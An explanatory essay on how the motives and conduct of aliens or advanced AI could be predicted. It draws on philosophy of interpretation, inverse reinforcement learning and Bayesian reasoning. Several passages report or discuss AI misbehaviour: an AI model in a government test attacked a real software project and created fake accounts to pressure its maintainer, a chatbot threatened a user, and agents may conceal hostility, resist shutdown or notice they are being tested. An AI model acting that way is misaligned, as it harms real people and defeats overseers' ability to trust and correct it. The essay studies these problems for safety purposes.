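# Predicting how advanced non-human agents with unknown motives would treat humans

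## What does it mean to predict the conduct of an agent whose motives are unknown?

Astronomers, philosophers and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers share the problem of predicting how an advanced non-human agent would treat humans. The agent could be a civilisation from another planet or an AI system that plans and acts better than the people around it. Either way, what happens to humans may depend largely on what the agent wants, which nobody knows.

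Everyday predictions about people rarely involve unknown motives. A driver assumes without thinking that the car behind will brake, because hardly anyone wants a collision. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) points out in *The Superintelligent Will* that human minds are very similar compared with the range of possible minds. The political theorist Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill may seem very different, but their brains are nearly identical. People tend to project human motives even onto minds outside this narrow human range. Bostrom borrows an example from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who describes old pulp magazine covers on which a bug-eyed monster carries off a woman in a torn dress, as though a creature with a wholly different evolutionary history would find her attractive.

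Predicting an agent's conduct means judging how likely each kind of conduct is, and under what circumstances, which is harder than listing the possibilities. Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman (2011), in *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?*, sorted imaginable encounters by whether they would be good, neutral or bad for humans, but did not assign them probabilities. They warn that the large number of harmful scenarios does not make harm likely.

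### Agents and their goals

An agent is anything whose behaviour people can usefully explain as the pursuit of goals in light of its beliefs. A chess program counts as an agent, at least when playing chess, because someone who knows the rules and assumes the program wants to win can often predict its next move without reading its code. Assuming that a falling stone wants to reach the ground adds nothing to what we already know from gravity, so the stone is not an agent.

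This definition does not require an agent to have an inner life. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise defines abilities such as deception and long-range planning by a system's observable outputs and their effects, and leaves open whether the system experiences anything. A whole civilisation can also be treated as an agent, though this is a simplification. Baum and colleagues note that an alien society might have factions with different objectives, as human society does, and that humans could then receive mixed signals or an encounter could change course after a shift in leadership.

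Goals come in chains, as the philosopher David Hume illustrated in his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). If you ask a man why he exercises, he will say that he wants to keep his health. If you ask why he wants health, he will say that sickness is painful. If you then ask why he hates pain, he has no further answer. Exercise and health are instrumental goals, which he wants because they help him achieve something else. Avoiding pain is a final goal, which he wants for its own sake. Hume adds that the man might instead say he needs health for his work, work for money, and money for pleasure. Hume argues that the chain must stop somewhere, because one thing cannot forever be the reason for wanting another.

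In Hume's account, a person's chain of reasons for acting ends in something that accords with human feeling, but a non-human agent's chain need not end there. Bostrom imagines machines whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to calculate the digits of pi without end. His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any final goal could in principle go with almost any level of intelligence. When people say that an agent's motives are unknown, the unknown part is usually the final goal. They may still be able to guess some of the intermediate goals.

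### What an agent wants, what it can do and what it does

A prisoner who wants to escape but cannot pick the lock stays in the cell all night, and a guard who has the key but does not want to leave his post stays in the building. To someone who recorded only their movements, they would seem to behave in much the same way, even though they differ in what they want and what they are able to do.

Discussions of AI risk separate capability, propensity and opportunity more carefully than ordinary talk does. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes loss of control as a situation in which an AI system operates outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. For this to happen, the system would need both the capability to undermine human control and a propensity to use that capability harmfully, and people would have to deploy it somewhere that gave it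 the opportunity, for instance with internet access and permission to run code or move money.

The word "propensity" causes much confusion about AI motives because it can refer to both conduct and motive. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priotities* (2026) explains propensities as how often and why AI systems use certain capabilities. A good enough record of a system's conduct can show how often it uses them, but explaining why requires knowing its motives. The term "misaligned" is similarly ambiguous. The International AI Safety Report uses it both for systems with goals that conflict with what developers, users or society intend and for systems with a propensity to behave in conflicting ways. The report gives the example of an early chatbot that told a user it could blackmail, hack and ruin him. Nobody had intended such messages, so the chatbot was misaligned in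 the behavioural sense, but the messages alone do not show whether it had a goal that the threats served.

An agent's conduct also depends on its options. In a 2025 essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers an employee deciding whether to hack her company's payment system and steal from it. In his account, she compares her best dishonest option with her best honest one. Her choice depends on how content she is with her job, how much she wants what the money would buy, how she feels about what she would have to do to get it, how likely she is to succeed, and how bad it would be to fail. Better security may keep her honest by lowering her chance of success, without changing her character. Carlsmith calls this option control. He distinguishes it from motivation control, such as a childhood lesson that stealing is wrong, which may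 keep her honest even when stealing would be easy. He thinks most of the good behaviour people get from one another comes from a mixture of the two.

An agent's conduct can change while its motives stay the same. An employee who stole nothing last year may steal this year if her company drops its security checks. A forecaster who knows what she wants has some chance of predicting this, while one who knows only her clean record will miss it. Conduct is what helps or hurts people, and the main reason to care about motives is that knowing them can help predict such changes in conduct.

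### Four kinds of conduct

An agent can treat humans in four broad ways. It can target them, harm them incidentally, leave them alone or help them. Baum and colleagues collected scenarios that include an example of each.

Targeting means acting against humans on purpose, and it does not require hatred. Baum and colleagues describe a civilisation that values civilisations for their own sake, sees humanity expanding, and strikes first because it concludes that humans will one day destroy others. Incidental harm is a side effect of pursuing something else. Alien visitors might crush people by accident during an unrelated manoeuvre, much as humans have wiped out species before noticing they existed. Visitors leave humans alone if they pass Earth and humans notice them no more than a sea anemone notices the scuba diver photographing it. A civilisation helps if its first message includes advice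 on avoiding technological catastrophe.

The visitors who crush people and the visitors who drift by may both be indifferent, meaning that they give no weight, for or against, to what happens to humans. Their conduct then differs only because of where the humans happened to be. Predicting how an indifferent agent will treat people therefore requires a further premise about what the agent is doing and whether people are in the way.

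An agent that leaves humans alone may be indifferent to them or may be watching them with great interest, so we can't safely infer its motive from this conduct. For example, one proposed explanation for why we haven't detected extraterrestrials, the zoo hypothesis, is that they deliberately hide from humanity and treat Earth as a kind of wildlife preserve.

A useful test for distinguishing targeting from incidental harm is whether the agent would have acted the same way had nobody been there. If so, the harm is incidental, even if the agent knowingly accepts the deaths. In Douglas Adams's *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, aliens demolish Earth to make way for a hyperspace bypass. Baum and colleagues list this under intentional harm, since the builders choose destruction as a means to something they value. By this test, however, the harm is incidental, because the builders would presumably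 have demolished an empty planet on the same route. Had the inhabitants fought back and the builders first destroyed their armies, that part of the operation would have been targeting.

All four labels describe what the agent does, not how things turn out. Baum and colleagues sort encounters by outcome, so they place a failed invasion among the beneficial ones. In H. G. Wells's *The War of the Worlds*, the Martians attack and then die of earthly microbes, and the survivors gain a victory and perhaps some technology to study. Under the four labels, the Martians' conduct is targeting throughout.

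### Extraterrestrials and AI

The two main cases differ most in what people can find out. Nobody has met an alien, decades of listening have turned up no artificial signal, and searches of the Solar System have found no artefacts. Baum and colleagues observe that an exchange with a planet fifty light years away, close by galactic standards, would take a century, so even a cooperative civilisation would be hard to question. Aliens may already be learning about humans from the radio and television broadcasts that have been leaking into space for about a hundred years. Any civilisation able to make contact would probably have more advanced technology than humans, in which case its wishes would largely determine how the encounter went.

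Unlike extraterrestrials, AI systems are built by people, who choose the training, keep the records, and can put a system in the same situation repeatedly while changing one detail at a time. Even so, Bostrom thinks an AI's motives could be far less human-like than an extraterrestrial's. An alien would presumably be a product of evolution and might care about food, injury or offspring, but an artificial mind need not care about any of them.

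The question is pressing for AI in late 2026 because companies increasingly deploy AI agents on long tasks with growing autonomy, but developers cannot yet guarantee that the agents will behave as intended, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. In July 2026, some AI agents acted against real people during AISI's tests.

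That incident shows that people can know much more about what an agent did than about why it did it. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the most serious case involved Mythos 5, a model made by Anthropic. During a cybersecurity exercise, the model attempted a supply-chain attack, which means slipping malicious code into software that other people rely on. It submitted the code to a real project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The attempt did no real-world harm. AISI first published an account of what had happened, then investigated why.

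Investigators can study an AI model's motives in ways that aren't available to anyone studying extraterrestrials. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the test as a simulation, ran the model through it, read its reasoning and asked it questions. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated and part of the exercise, but its justifications for this were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it stated that an attack would harm real people. Its attacks therefore can't simply be explained as an honest mistake about whether its targets were real. The investigators found similar results in models from other companies.

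### Four routes to a prediction

Bostrom describes three ways to predict the motives of a superintelligent machine, one far more capable than any human. The first, which he calls predictability through design competence, applies if the designers can give a machine a particular goal and ensure that it keeps that goal. One can then predict that the machine will pursue it. Anyone who knows who will build the machine and what they will want can make this prediction before the machine exists. Bostrom had already written in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) that it would be up to the designers to specify a superintelligence's original motivations, which might be to serve humanity or to make as many paperclips as possible.

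A prediction based on what an agent's designers wanted can fail because it assumes that they succeeded. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* recounts an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. A prediction based on what the researchers wanted would have been right throughout training but wrong once the coin was moved.

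The second route is inheritance. If engineers scanned a human brain in fine detail and ran a working copy of it as software, the copy might keep the original person's motives, perhaps even after upgrades had made it much more intelligent. Bostrom advises caution here too, because the copying or the upgrades could corrupt those motives. Strictly, inheritance applies only to machines made directly from a human template. Extraterrestrials have no such template, so the most one can say is that evolution probably shaped their motives too.

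The remaining method on Bostrom's list doesn't require knowing the agent's final goal, and it is the only one of the three that applies to both aliens and machines. Some instrumental goals are useful for almost any purpose. A machine that counts sand and a machine that calculates pi will both get further if nobody switches them off, so each has a reason to prevent it. Bostrom calls these convergent instrumental reasons. He expects the method to work better for more intelligent agents, since they are more likely to notice what would serve their ends. The method can be used to predict what an agent will seek, but not the steps it will take, which may be ones no human would have thought of.

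A fourth basis for prediction is observed behaviour, which people rely on most with one another. Bostrom was writing about machines that did not yet exist, so he had no behaviour to observe. There is now a great deal of it, at least for AI. But observers see only what an agent does and have to infer why. A neighbour who sees Hume's man exercising every morning may conclude that he wants to stay healthy. She cannot tell from the exercise whether he is afraid of pain or needs to keep earning money, and the difference would matter if someone offered him a well-paid job that was bad for his health.

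## Can an agent's motives be inferred from its behaviour?

People constantly infer each other's motives from behaviour, and they are usually right. Anyone who sees a woman running towards a bus with her arm raised will conclude that she wants to catch it. Philosophers have tried to explain how such inferences work, and computer scientists have turned them into algorithms. In every version, the observer has to add to what she sees an assumption about how sensibly the agent acts, and usually another about what such agents tend to want.

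### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett, in *True Believers* (1981), describes three ways of predicting what a thing will do. The physical stance uses its physical makeup and the laws of physics. The design stance assumes that it will do what it was designed to do. Most people use this stance to predict when an alarm clock will ring, without knowing whether the clock runs on a spring or a battery. The intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent. The observer works out what the agent ought to believe, given its position in the world, and what it ought to want, then predicts that it will do whatever would best satisfy those wants if those beliefs were true.

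Predicting what people will do from their beliefs and desires works very well. Dennett imagines a human competing with a Martian who can calculate the path of every particle. Both watch a Mrs Gardner answer the phone and hear that somebody is coming home within the hour, bringing the boss to dinner and picking up some wine. The human predicts that a car will soon stop in the drive and that two people will get out, one of them holding a bottle. The Martian can predict this only by computing every junction and near-collision on the journey, so the human's prediction looks like magic to him.

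Dennett's method depends heavily on assumptions about what an agent ought to believe and want. The observer starts by assuming that the agent is perfectly rational and lowers her estimate as circumstances require. She also starts with a familiar list of desires: survival, absence of pain, food, comfort, procreation and entertainment. Anyone who ascribes a bizarre desire has to justify it with a special story. This default works well for people, but an observer of Bostrom's sand-counting machine would need a special story from the outset and would have little idea which one to tell.

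Dennett also offers a way to spot explanations that fit too easily. One could say that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. This fits the lectern's behaviour perfectly, but only because someone chose the belief and desire to match it. Like the falling stone's supposed wish to reach the ground, they predict nothing new.

Dennett expects fewer rival interpretations to fit a system as it becomes more complicated. The states of a simple thermostat could equally well be about the water level in a tank or the speed of a train if someone wired it up differently. If engineers gave it eyes, ears, some knowledge of geography and the job of buying its own fuel, hardly any other interpretation would fit. Dennett accepts that two very different interpretations of an agent could in principle do equally well, but he thinks this possibility is negligible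 in practice for human beings.

### Interpreting a stranger from scratch

Other philosophers have asked what an observer could work out about someone she knew nothing about. W. V. O. Quine imagined a linguist in the jungle who sees a rabbit run past and hears a local man say "Gavagai". She guesses that he means "Lo, a rabbit", because that is what she would say. But wherever there is a rabbit there is also an undetached part of a rabbit, so he could mean that instead. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains that she will never learn which he means by asking him "Gavagai?" in front of more rabbits.

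Quine's student Donald Davidson extended this problem from words to beliefs. What a speaker says depends both on what his words mean and on what he believes, and the interpreter knows neither. Davidson's solution is the principle of charity, by which the interpreter assumes that the speaker reasons logically and, in simple cases, believes what she would believe in his place. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*, he thought she must assume logic because someone whose behaviour showed too little consistency would have no thoughts to interpret, so the assumption is neither a courtesy nor a guess about the speaker's intelligence. Several interpretations may still fit equally well, but Davidson considered this harmless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* reports that he compared them to the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales, which assign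 different numbers to the same temperatures.

In *Radical Interpretation*, David Lewis (1974) supposes that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, and asks how those facts settle what Karl believes, wants and means. Two of his principles bear on motives. Under the Rationalization Principle, we should ascribe to Karl beliefs and desires that give him good reasons for what he does. More exactly, given those beliefs and desires, whatever he does should have the highest expected utility of the options open to him. An option's expected utility is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Under Lewis's version of the Principle of Charity, a single set of basic values must produce roughly our desires when combined with our beliefs, and roughly Karl's desires when combined with his beliefs. Karl may have learned to like raw eel, but his basic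 values must be much the same as everyone else's.

Lewis's principles come from what he calls our common-sense theory of persons, and he claims only that they hold for human beings, with some exceptions. They therefore do not justify assuming that something that is not a person shares our values.

The Rationalization Principle can also leave an agent's motives uncertain even when the agent is perfectly rational. Suppose a probe from another star would use up to ten units of fuel to attempt a landing on Earth. It might value a landing at 100 and think it has a 10% chance of success, or value it at 20 and think the chance is 50%. The expected utility is 10 either way, so this choice does not show how much the probe wants to land. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory* that even a complete record of its choices might not settle this. In the decision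 theory Lewis and Davidson relied on, an interpreter who knew every choice an agent was disposed to make would often still be unable to tell which of two things the agent thought more likely, unless there were no limit to how much the agent could value an outcome. Other decision theories allow beliefs to be identified more precisely, but Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue that these theories either require more coherence than any real agent has or rely on facts about the agent's mind that the interpreter has yet to discover.

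### Computing a reward function from choices

Computer scientists study a version of this problem called inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer gives a system a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each outcome, and the system learns which actions earn the most reward. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from what an agent does and looks for the reward function it is maximising. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) describes the agent's world as a set of situations, the actions available in each, and the probability that each action leads to each next situation. The agent's policy is the list of what it does in every situation.

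Suppose a rover of unknown origin passes a lake 2 kilometres from its base every morning and drives on to a ridge 5 kilometres from the base, losing one unit of whatever it values for each kilometre it drives. If it is choosing optimally, the ridge must be worth at least 3 units more to it than the lake. This narrows down the rover's goals, but many pairs of values for the lake and the ridge satisfy the condition. An observer who doesn't know how much the rover loses by driving can't even rule out that it values nothing, since an agent that values nothing loses nothing by driving to the ridge.

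Ng and Russell therefore first characterise all the reward functions for which the observed policy is optimal. To choose one of them, researchers add a criterion. This criterion varies with the application, according to lecture notes on *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* from the Indian Institute of Science. One common choice is the reward function under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. An observer can also narrow the set by watching the agent in other surroundings, for instance after a landslide has blocked the road to the ridge.

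All this assumes that the agent acts optimally, and people often don't. Many later methods assume instead that the agent is noisily rational, meaning that it makes random mistakes, but serious ones less often. In the usual formula, the probability of an action is proportional to *e* raised to the power of its value, so an agent choosing between two actions picks one worth one unit more than the other about 73% of the time. But human mistakes are not random. If a man wants to stop smoking but lights a cigarette every evening, an algorithm that assumes noisy rationality will count each cigarette as further evidence that he wants to smoke.

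### One behaviour, opposite motives

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that an agent's goals and mistakes cannot both be inferred from its behaviour alone. They were considering a machine trying to learn what a person wants, but the proof also applies to a person inferring a non-human agent's goals.

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" splits an agent into a reward function *R*, which represents what it wants, and a planner *p*, which turns those wants into actions and contains all of the agent's skill, bias and stupidity. The planner applied to the reward function gives the agent's policy π, so *p*(*R*) = π. The observer knows π and has to work back to *p* and *R*. For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function.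 The planner may be very odd, but without assumptions about planners, the observer has no grounds for rejecting it.

Three of the possible splits are especially simple, and Armstrong and Mindermann call them degenerate. Applied to the rover, they come out as follows.

- The rover is perfectly rational. It gets a reward of 1 for doing exactly what it does in each situation and 0 for anything else, and it always takes the action with the highest reward.
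- The rover is perfectly anti-rational. The rewards are the same with a minus sign in front, and it always takes the action with the lowest reward. It hates everything it does and does it unfailingly.
- The rover has no preferences. Its reward function is zero everywhere, and its planner produces the same behaviour whatever reward function one feeds into it.

All three agree with everything the rover has done and would do. Most people would reject them in favour of something like "it is looking for minerals and overestimates how many there are on the ridge". A scientist would probably defend that preference by appealing to Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a full description of the planner and the reward function.

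The degenerate splits do extremely well by this measure. Running the planner on the reward function must reproduce the policy, so no split that fits can be much simpler than the policy. Each degenerate split is close to this minimum because it consists of the policy plus a few lines of code. The believable split has to contain more information, because it must specify how far each of the agent's actions falls short of its own interests, and such facts are intricate. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A complete account of those people's irrationality would have to include the size of this effect and why it seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

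The last step, that the believable split is more complex, is a conjecture backed by argument. The proof covers a different result, which may matter more. If we negate the reward function in the believable split and alter the planner to reverse the sign again before it starts, the behaviour is unchanged and the program is barely longer. So even if the believable split were as simple as any other, we could not use Occam's razor to distinguish an agent that wants something from one that wants the opposite and always acts against that desire by mistake.

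Several people suggested ways around this, and Armstrong and Mindermann respond to them in an appendix. Counting the program's running time as well as its length doesn't help, because a planner that ignores its reward function runs as fast as the policy. Requiring a simple reward function favours the agent with no preferences, and requiring a simple planner favours the perfectly rational and perfectly anti-rational ones. If the planner and the reward function must be about equally complex, one degenerate split could cover half of the situations and another the rest. The result depends on the programming language, since someone could invent a language in which the believable split had the shortest possible name, but they would already need to know which split that was.

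Armstrong and Mindermann suppose that the observer knows the agent's entire policy, so she can predict everything it will do without knowing how its behaviour splits into goals and planning ability. The split matters once the agent's abilities change. If engineers improve the rover's planning and leave its goals alone, a rover that wanted to reach the ridge will get there faster, while one that wanted to avoid the ridge and kept going there by mistake will stop going. What one could offer the rover in a bargain also depends on the split. Someone trying to serve its interests might do it great harm, because for any course of action, some reward function that fits the rover's behaviour makes the loss at least half as large as the worst possible loss.

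### Assumptions that restore the inference

Armstrong and Mindermann allow that motives may be knowable. People constantly judge one another's wishes and weaknesses, and their judgements often agree, so they must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they did not learn from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, which are beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour. Given a few of them, data might be enough to infer the rest. Some researchers have already inferred people's preferences together with particular biases, such as short-sighted planning, by specifying in advance what form the bias could take.

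This would hardly have surprised Lewis, who wrote in 1974 that if anyone proved that two different interpretations could satisfy all his principles perfectly, this would only show that some principles were still missing. His existing principles already rule out the degenerate splits in Karl's case. An anti-rational Karl violates the Rationalization Principle, and a Karl who wants whatever he does has no recognisable human values. Dennett's objection to the lectern also applies to the perfectly rational rover, since an observer who assigns it a reward for doing whatever it does has fitted the desire to the behaviour. These are good reasons to reject the degenerate splits, but they are normative assumptions in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, and whether humans may apply them to a mind that isn't human is a separate question.

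Some of these assumptions probably carry over to non-human agents. Whatever its origin or physical makeup, an agent with good sensors is likely to believe there is a wall in front of it when there is one. It is also reasonable to assume that an agent is competent, at least in areas where it keeps succeeding at difficult things. Inverse reinforcement learning may even work better on an advanced agent than on a human, because the agent would make fewer mistakes. Although it is logically possible for a civilisation that crosses interstellar space to be anti-rational, consistently acting against its own goals, it is hard to see how one could arise that built a working starship while aiming not to leave home.

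It is much harder to justify assuming that an agent shares our values. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual schemes*, Davidson held that an interpreter could never have grounds for concluding that someone else's concepts or beliefs were utterly unlike her own. If he was right, any alien that humans can understand at all will agree with them about many things. McGinn disputes this in *Radical interpretation and epistemology*, arguing that interpretation can begin with what the subject perceives and does not need charity (the assumption that the subject's beliefs are mostly true). But even if Davidson was right, shared beliefs do not establish shared values. Two creatures can agree completely about where the rabbits are when one wants to protect them and the other wants to eat them.

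The intentional stance may also succeed partly because the people who use it are alike. In *The intentional stance and cultural learning*, John Michael proposes that young children use the stance to learn from the adults around them, which makes the children more like those adults and easier for others to interpret. An extraterrestrial would not have gone through this process with us.

In his 1983 *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, Lewis argues that we should interpret an individual partly through other members of its kind. If one pocket calculator has a manufacturing fault, we still interpret its internal states as we would those of a normal calculator of that model. With a single visitor of unknown species, we have no other members to compare it with. With an AI model, there may be thousands of identical copies, which would help to show that one of them is faulty but wouldn't help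 anyone who was unsure how to interpret the standard model.

### An agent that hides its motives

So far we have assumed that the agent is not trying to mislead anyone. Lewis thought that one can normally infer a person's beliefs from what he is disposed to say, unless he has a special reason for deception or secrecy. To know whether Karl has such a reason, the interpreter needs some idea of what Karl wants. In one procedure that Lewis considers, she starts by applying the Principle of Charity and provisionally assumes that Karl wants what she would want. This is sensible with Karl, but with an agent that may be hostile, she would be assuming what she needs to find out.

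A numerical example shows how little good behaviour may prove. Suppose an agent is friendly, careless, or hostile and concealing it. Before seeing it act, an observer gives these hypotheses prior probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10%. On each occasion, a friendly agent is certain to do no harm, and so is a hostile agent that is biding its time. A careless agent has a 95% chance of doing no harm each time, independently of what happened before.

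The agent then behaves harmlessly 50 times in a row. To apply Bayes' rule, the observer multiplies each prior by the probability of that record under the hypothesis. This gives 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 for the friendly agent, 0.4 × 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.031 for the careless one, and 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 for the concealing one. The observer then divides each result by their total, about 0.631, to get the posteriors, the probabilities after the evidence.

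| Harmless occasions | Friendly | Careless | Hostile but concealing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| 25 | 70% | 16% | 14% |
| 50 | 79% | 5% | 16% |
| 100 | 83% | under 1% | 17% |

The record has nearly ruled out carelessness. The agent is now much more likely to be friendly than it seemed at the start, but it is also more likely to be hostile, because both hypotheses gained some of the probability that carelessness lost. Friendliness stays exactly five times as likely as concealment however long the record grows, because that ratio comes entirely from the priors. The same limit applies to any clean record that a patient enemy would also have produced, including the absence of any alien attack on Earth.

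Whether the observer is safer now depends on what kind of occasion comes next. Her estimate of the chance of harm on another ordinary occasion has fallen from 2% to about a quarter of 1%. But for an occasion on which a hostile agent could win, and would therefore certainly attack, her estimate has risen to 16% from an initial 12%, which included the ordinary risk of carelessness.

The example assumes flawless concealment, and even occasional slips would change the result a great deal. If a hostile agent gave itself away on one occasion in a hundred, the probability that the agent is hostile would be about 10% after 50 clean occasions, roughly where it began, and close to 0.1% after 500. A long clean record is therefore evidence against a concealer that occasionally slips, but not against one that never does. The more capable the agent, the less an observer can rely on slips.

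### Telling the friendly from the concealing

The observer can separate the two hypotheses only on occasions when friendly and hostile agents would act differently. The clearest are those on which the agent believes it could do harm successfully or without being caught. Suppose a concealing agent would seize such an opportunity half the time. If the agent in the example, after its 50 harmless occasions, passes up five such opportunities, the probability of concealment drops from 16% to about 0.6%.

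The calculation depends on what the agent believes about the opportunity, and this is where the difficulty of separating beliefs from desires matters most. If the agent suspects a trap nine times out of ten, and behaves well whenever it does, the same five occasions lower the probability of concealment only to about 13%. An observer who stages opportunities therefore has to find out whether the agent believes they are real. With AI systems, this is the problem of evaluation awareness, a system's recognition that it may be being tested.

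A friendly agent might sacrifice a good deal to help people, but so might a hostile one if it valued the trust it gained more than what it gave up. Such help is therefore strong evidence of friendliness only when the sacrifice exceeds anything the agent could hope to gain by deceiving people, for example when it hands over the means it would need for a later attack.

A mismatch between what an agent says and what it does can also reveal that it is lying. In *Rambling thoughts on rambling topics*, the philosopher Martin Stokhof considers a man who lies all the time. Other people can find him out because what he says is connected with what he does, and he does not fully control what he does. If he could lie in every sentence while acting just like everyone else, nobody could find him out.

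The only option left with an agent like that is to look at how it arrives at its actions. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who holds a very strong hand. Her opponent Bob can beat it only with one unlikely pair of cards, but he has been betting as though he has them. Alice calls. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to charm Bob by letting him win and think, based on his confidence, that he will. The two motives are opposites in this hand, but both lead her to call.

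One could learn more by watching Alice play a hand in which she knows Bob's cards, because her beliefs would no longer be in doubt. If she were a program, one could also read the procedure she follows. If the program estimates her chances of winning from the cards and calls when they are above one half, she wants money. If it estimates them from Bob's manner and calls when they are below one half, she wants Bob. Interpretability researchers attempt something similar with AI models. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that reading the program works only if the parts labelled "cards" and "chance of winning" really stand for those things, and the same caution applies to interpretability research.

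## Can motives be inferred from how an agent came to exist?

A hostile agent can fake good behaviour, and if it never slips, an observer cannot distinguish it from a friendly one by its record. She must then rely on her priors about its motives. She would have better grounds for those priors if she knew that natural selection had shaped the agent, or that engineers had designed or trained it, since an agent cannot choose how it came to exist.

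### Evolution

Bostrom thinks an evolved alien might well want what kept its ancestors alive. It could want to find food, air and a bearable temperature, to save energy, to avoid injury, disease and predators, and to reproduce and protect its young. If its species is social, it might also be loyal to its group, resent free-riders (those who take without contributing) and care what others think of it.

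These are guesses about what the alien would want for itself and its own kind, and they concern humans only indirectly. Group loyalty predicts kindness to humans if the alien counts them as part of its group, and may predict the opposite if it doesn't. Humans themselves have differed widely in whom they count as part of their group.

The zoologist Arik Kershenbaum thinks we can learn more from life on Earth. His book *The Zoologist's Guide to the Galaxy* (2020) relies on convergent evolution, in which unrelated lineages evolve similar features because they face similar challenges (Quanta Magazine, *Arik Kershenbaum on Why Alien Life May Be Like Life on Earth*, 2021). The octopus's eye, for example, is built much like a human's, although the two evolved independently (University of Cambridge, *Map of life predicts ET*). Kershenbaum likewise argues that there are only so many ways to communicate,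 so the signals Earth's animals use, such as alarm calls, flashes of light and electrical pulses, probably cover most of those used on other planets (University of Cambridge, *The Zoologist's Guide*).

Separate lineages evolved similar eyes and signals because light and sound work the same way everywhere. An argument that they also evolve similar motives would have to rely on social life instead. Any group-living species has to deal with cheats, so many such species may come to resent them, which supports the social half of Bostrom's list. But every lineage we can compare evolved on one planet from a common ancestor, so we don't know how far the pattern extends.

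An agent with familiar motives could still harm humans. The palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris (2011), in *Predicting extraterrestrials*, likewise treats life on Earth as an excellent guide to life elsewhere. He thinks aliens would almost certainly not be repulsively unfamiliar but may well be very dangerous.

One dispute is whether a technological species would descend from hunters or from cooperators. In Air & Space Magazine's *The Science of Aliens, Part I*, an astrobiologist argues for both. Hunting rewards intelligence. A lion has to be smarter than an antelope, and a wolf, which is weaker than a mountain lion, has to anticipate its prey and communicate with its pack. But a species that only hunts may run out of prey. To develop technology, it needs a steadier food supply, a way of passing on knowledge, and enough tolerance of outsiders for new tools to spread, and constant aggression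 makes these harder to achieve. The article contrasts chimpanzees and gorillas, whose males compete and intimidate, with *Ardipithecus ramidus*, a human ancestor from over four million years ago. Its females chose their own partners, which the astrobiologist thinks made its groups calmer and more open to innovation.

The argument for predatory roots is weaker than the argument for cooperation, since gorillas and elephants are intelligent and eat plants. But the argument for cooperation concerns how members of a society treat one another, and they can also cooperate to attack outsiders, as an invading army does. The astrobiologist thinks the biggest threat might be a misunderstanding between two species that both have an aggressive past.

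### Deliberate design

If engineers designed an agent, an observer can ask what they wanted instead of speculating about ancestors, but she has to allow for failures like the agent that ignored the coin. Suppose she is 90% sure that an AI's makers wanted it to be harmless, and thinks they had an even chance of producing what they wanted. She can then be 45% confident that it is harmless by design, but she can infer very little from their intentions about what they would have produced by mistake.

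Makers may give an agent exactly the goal they specified and then regret it, as King Midas regretted his wish when everything he touched turned to gold. They may also not know how to give it the goal they want. Bostrom thinks it would be easier to build a machine that counts sand than one with human-like values. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, which uses human social and moral drives as a starting point for AI, describes finding code that would lead to good motives as an unsolved problem.

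Checking the result is also hard, and Carlsmith identifies this as the central difficulty in *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025). To find out directly whether a powerful AI would turn down a chance to seize control, its makers would have to give it a real chance, and if it took that chance, they could not try again.

### Training

The companies behind today's leading AI models train them rather than writing goals into them. They first adjust the huge quantity of numbers in a network until it predicts human writing well. Then they use reinforcement learning, scoring the model's attempts at tasks and adjusting the numbers to strengthen whatever led to high scores. The scores usually depend only on what the model does, in which case they do not favour either of two goals that produce the same behaviour on every training task.

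In *Why would an AI steer toward anything*, a supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe an AI that has learned to paint a barn red. It may care about red barns, but it may instead like moving its arm smoothly, getting approving looks or seeing bright colours. Any of these motives would get the barn painted, but they would lead to different behaviour if the AI became much more intelligent or found itself somewhere without a barn.

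Natural selection has produced similar mismatches. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, another supplement to the book, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that squirrels that hid nuts survived more winters, but squirrels probably hide nuts because they want to, perhaps without knowing that winter is coming. Humans like sweet food because sweetness used to be a good sign of nutrition, and they still like it now that the sweetest foods are bad for them. So even if we know what selection favoured in an evolved agent, we can't infer exactly what the agent wants.

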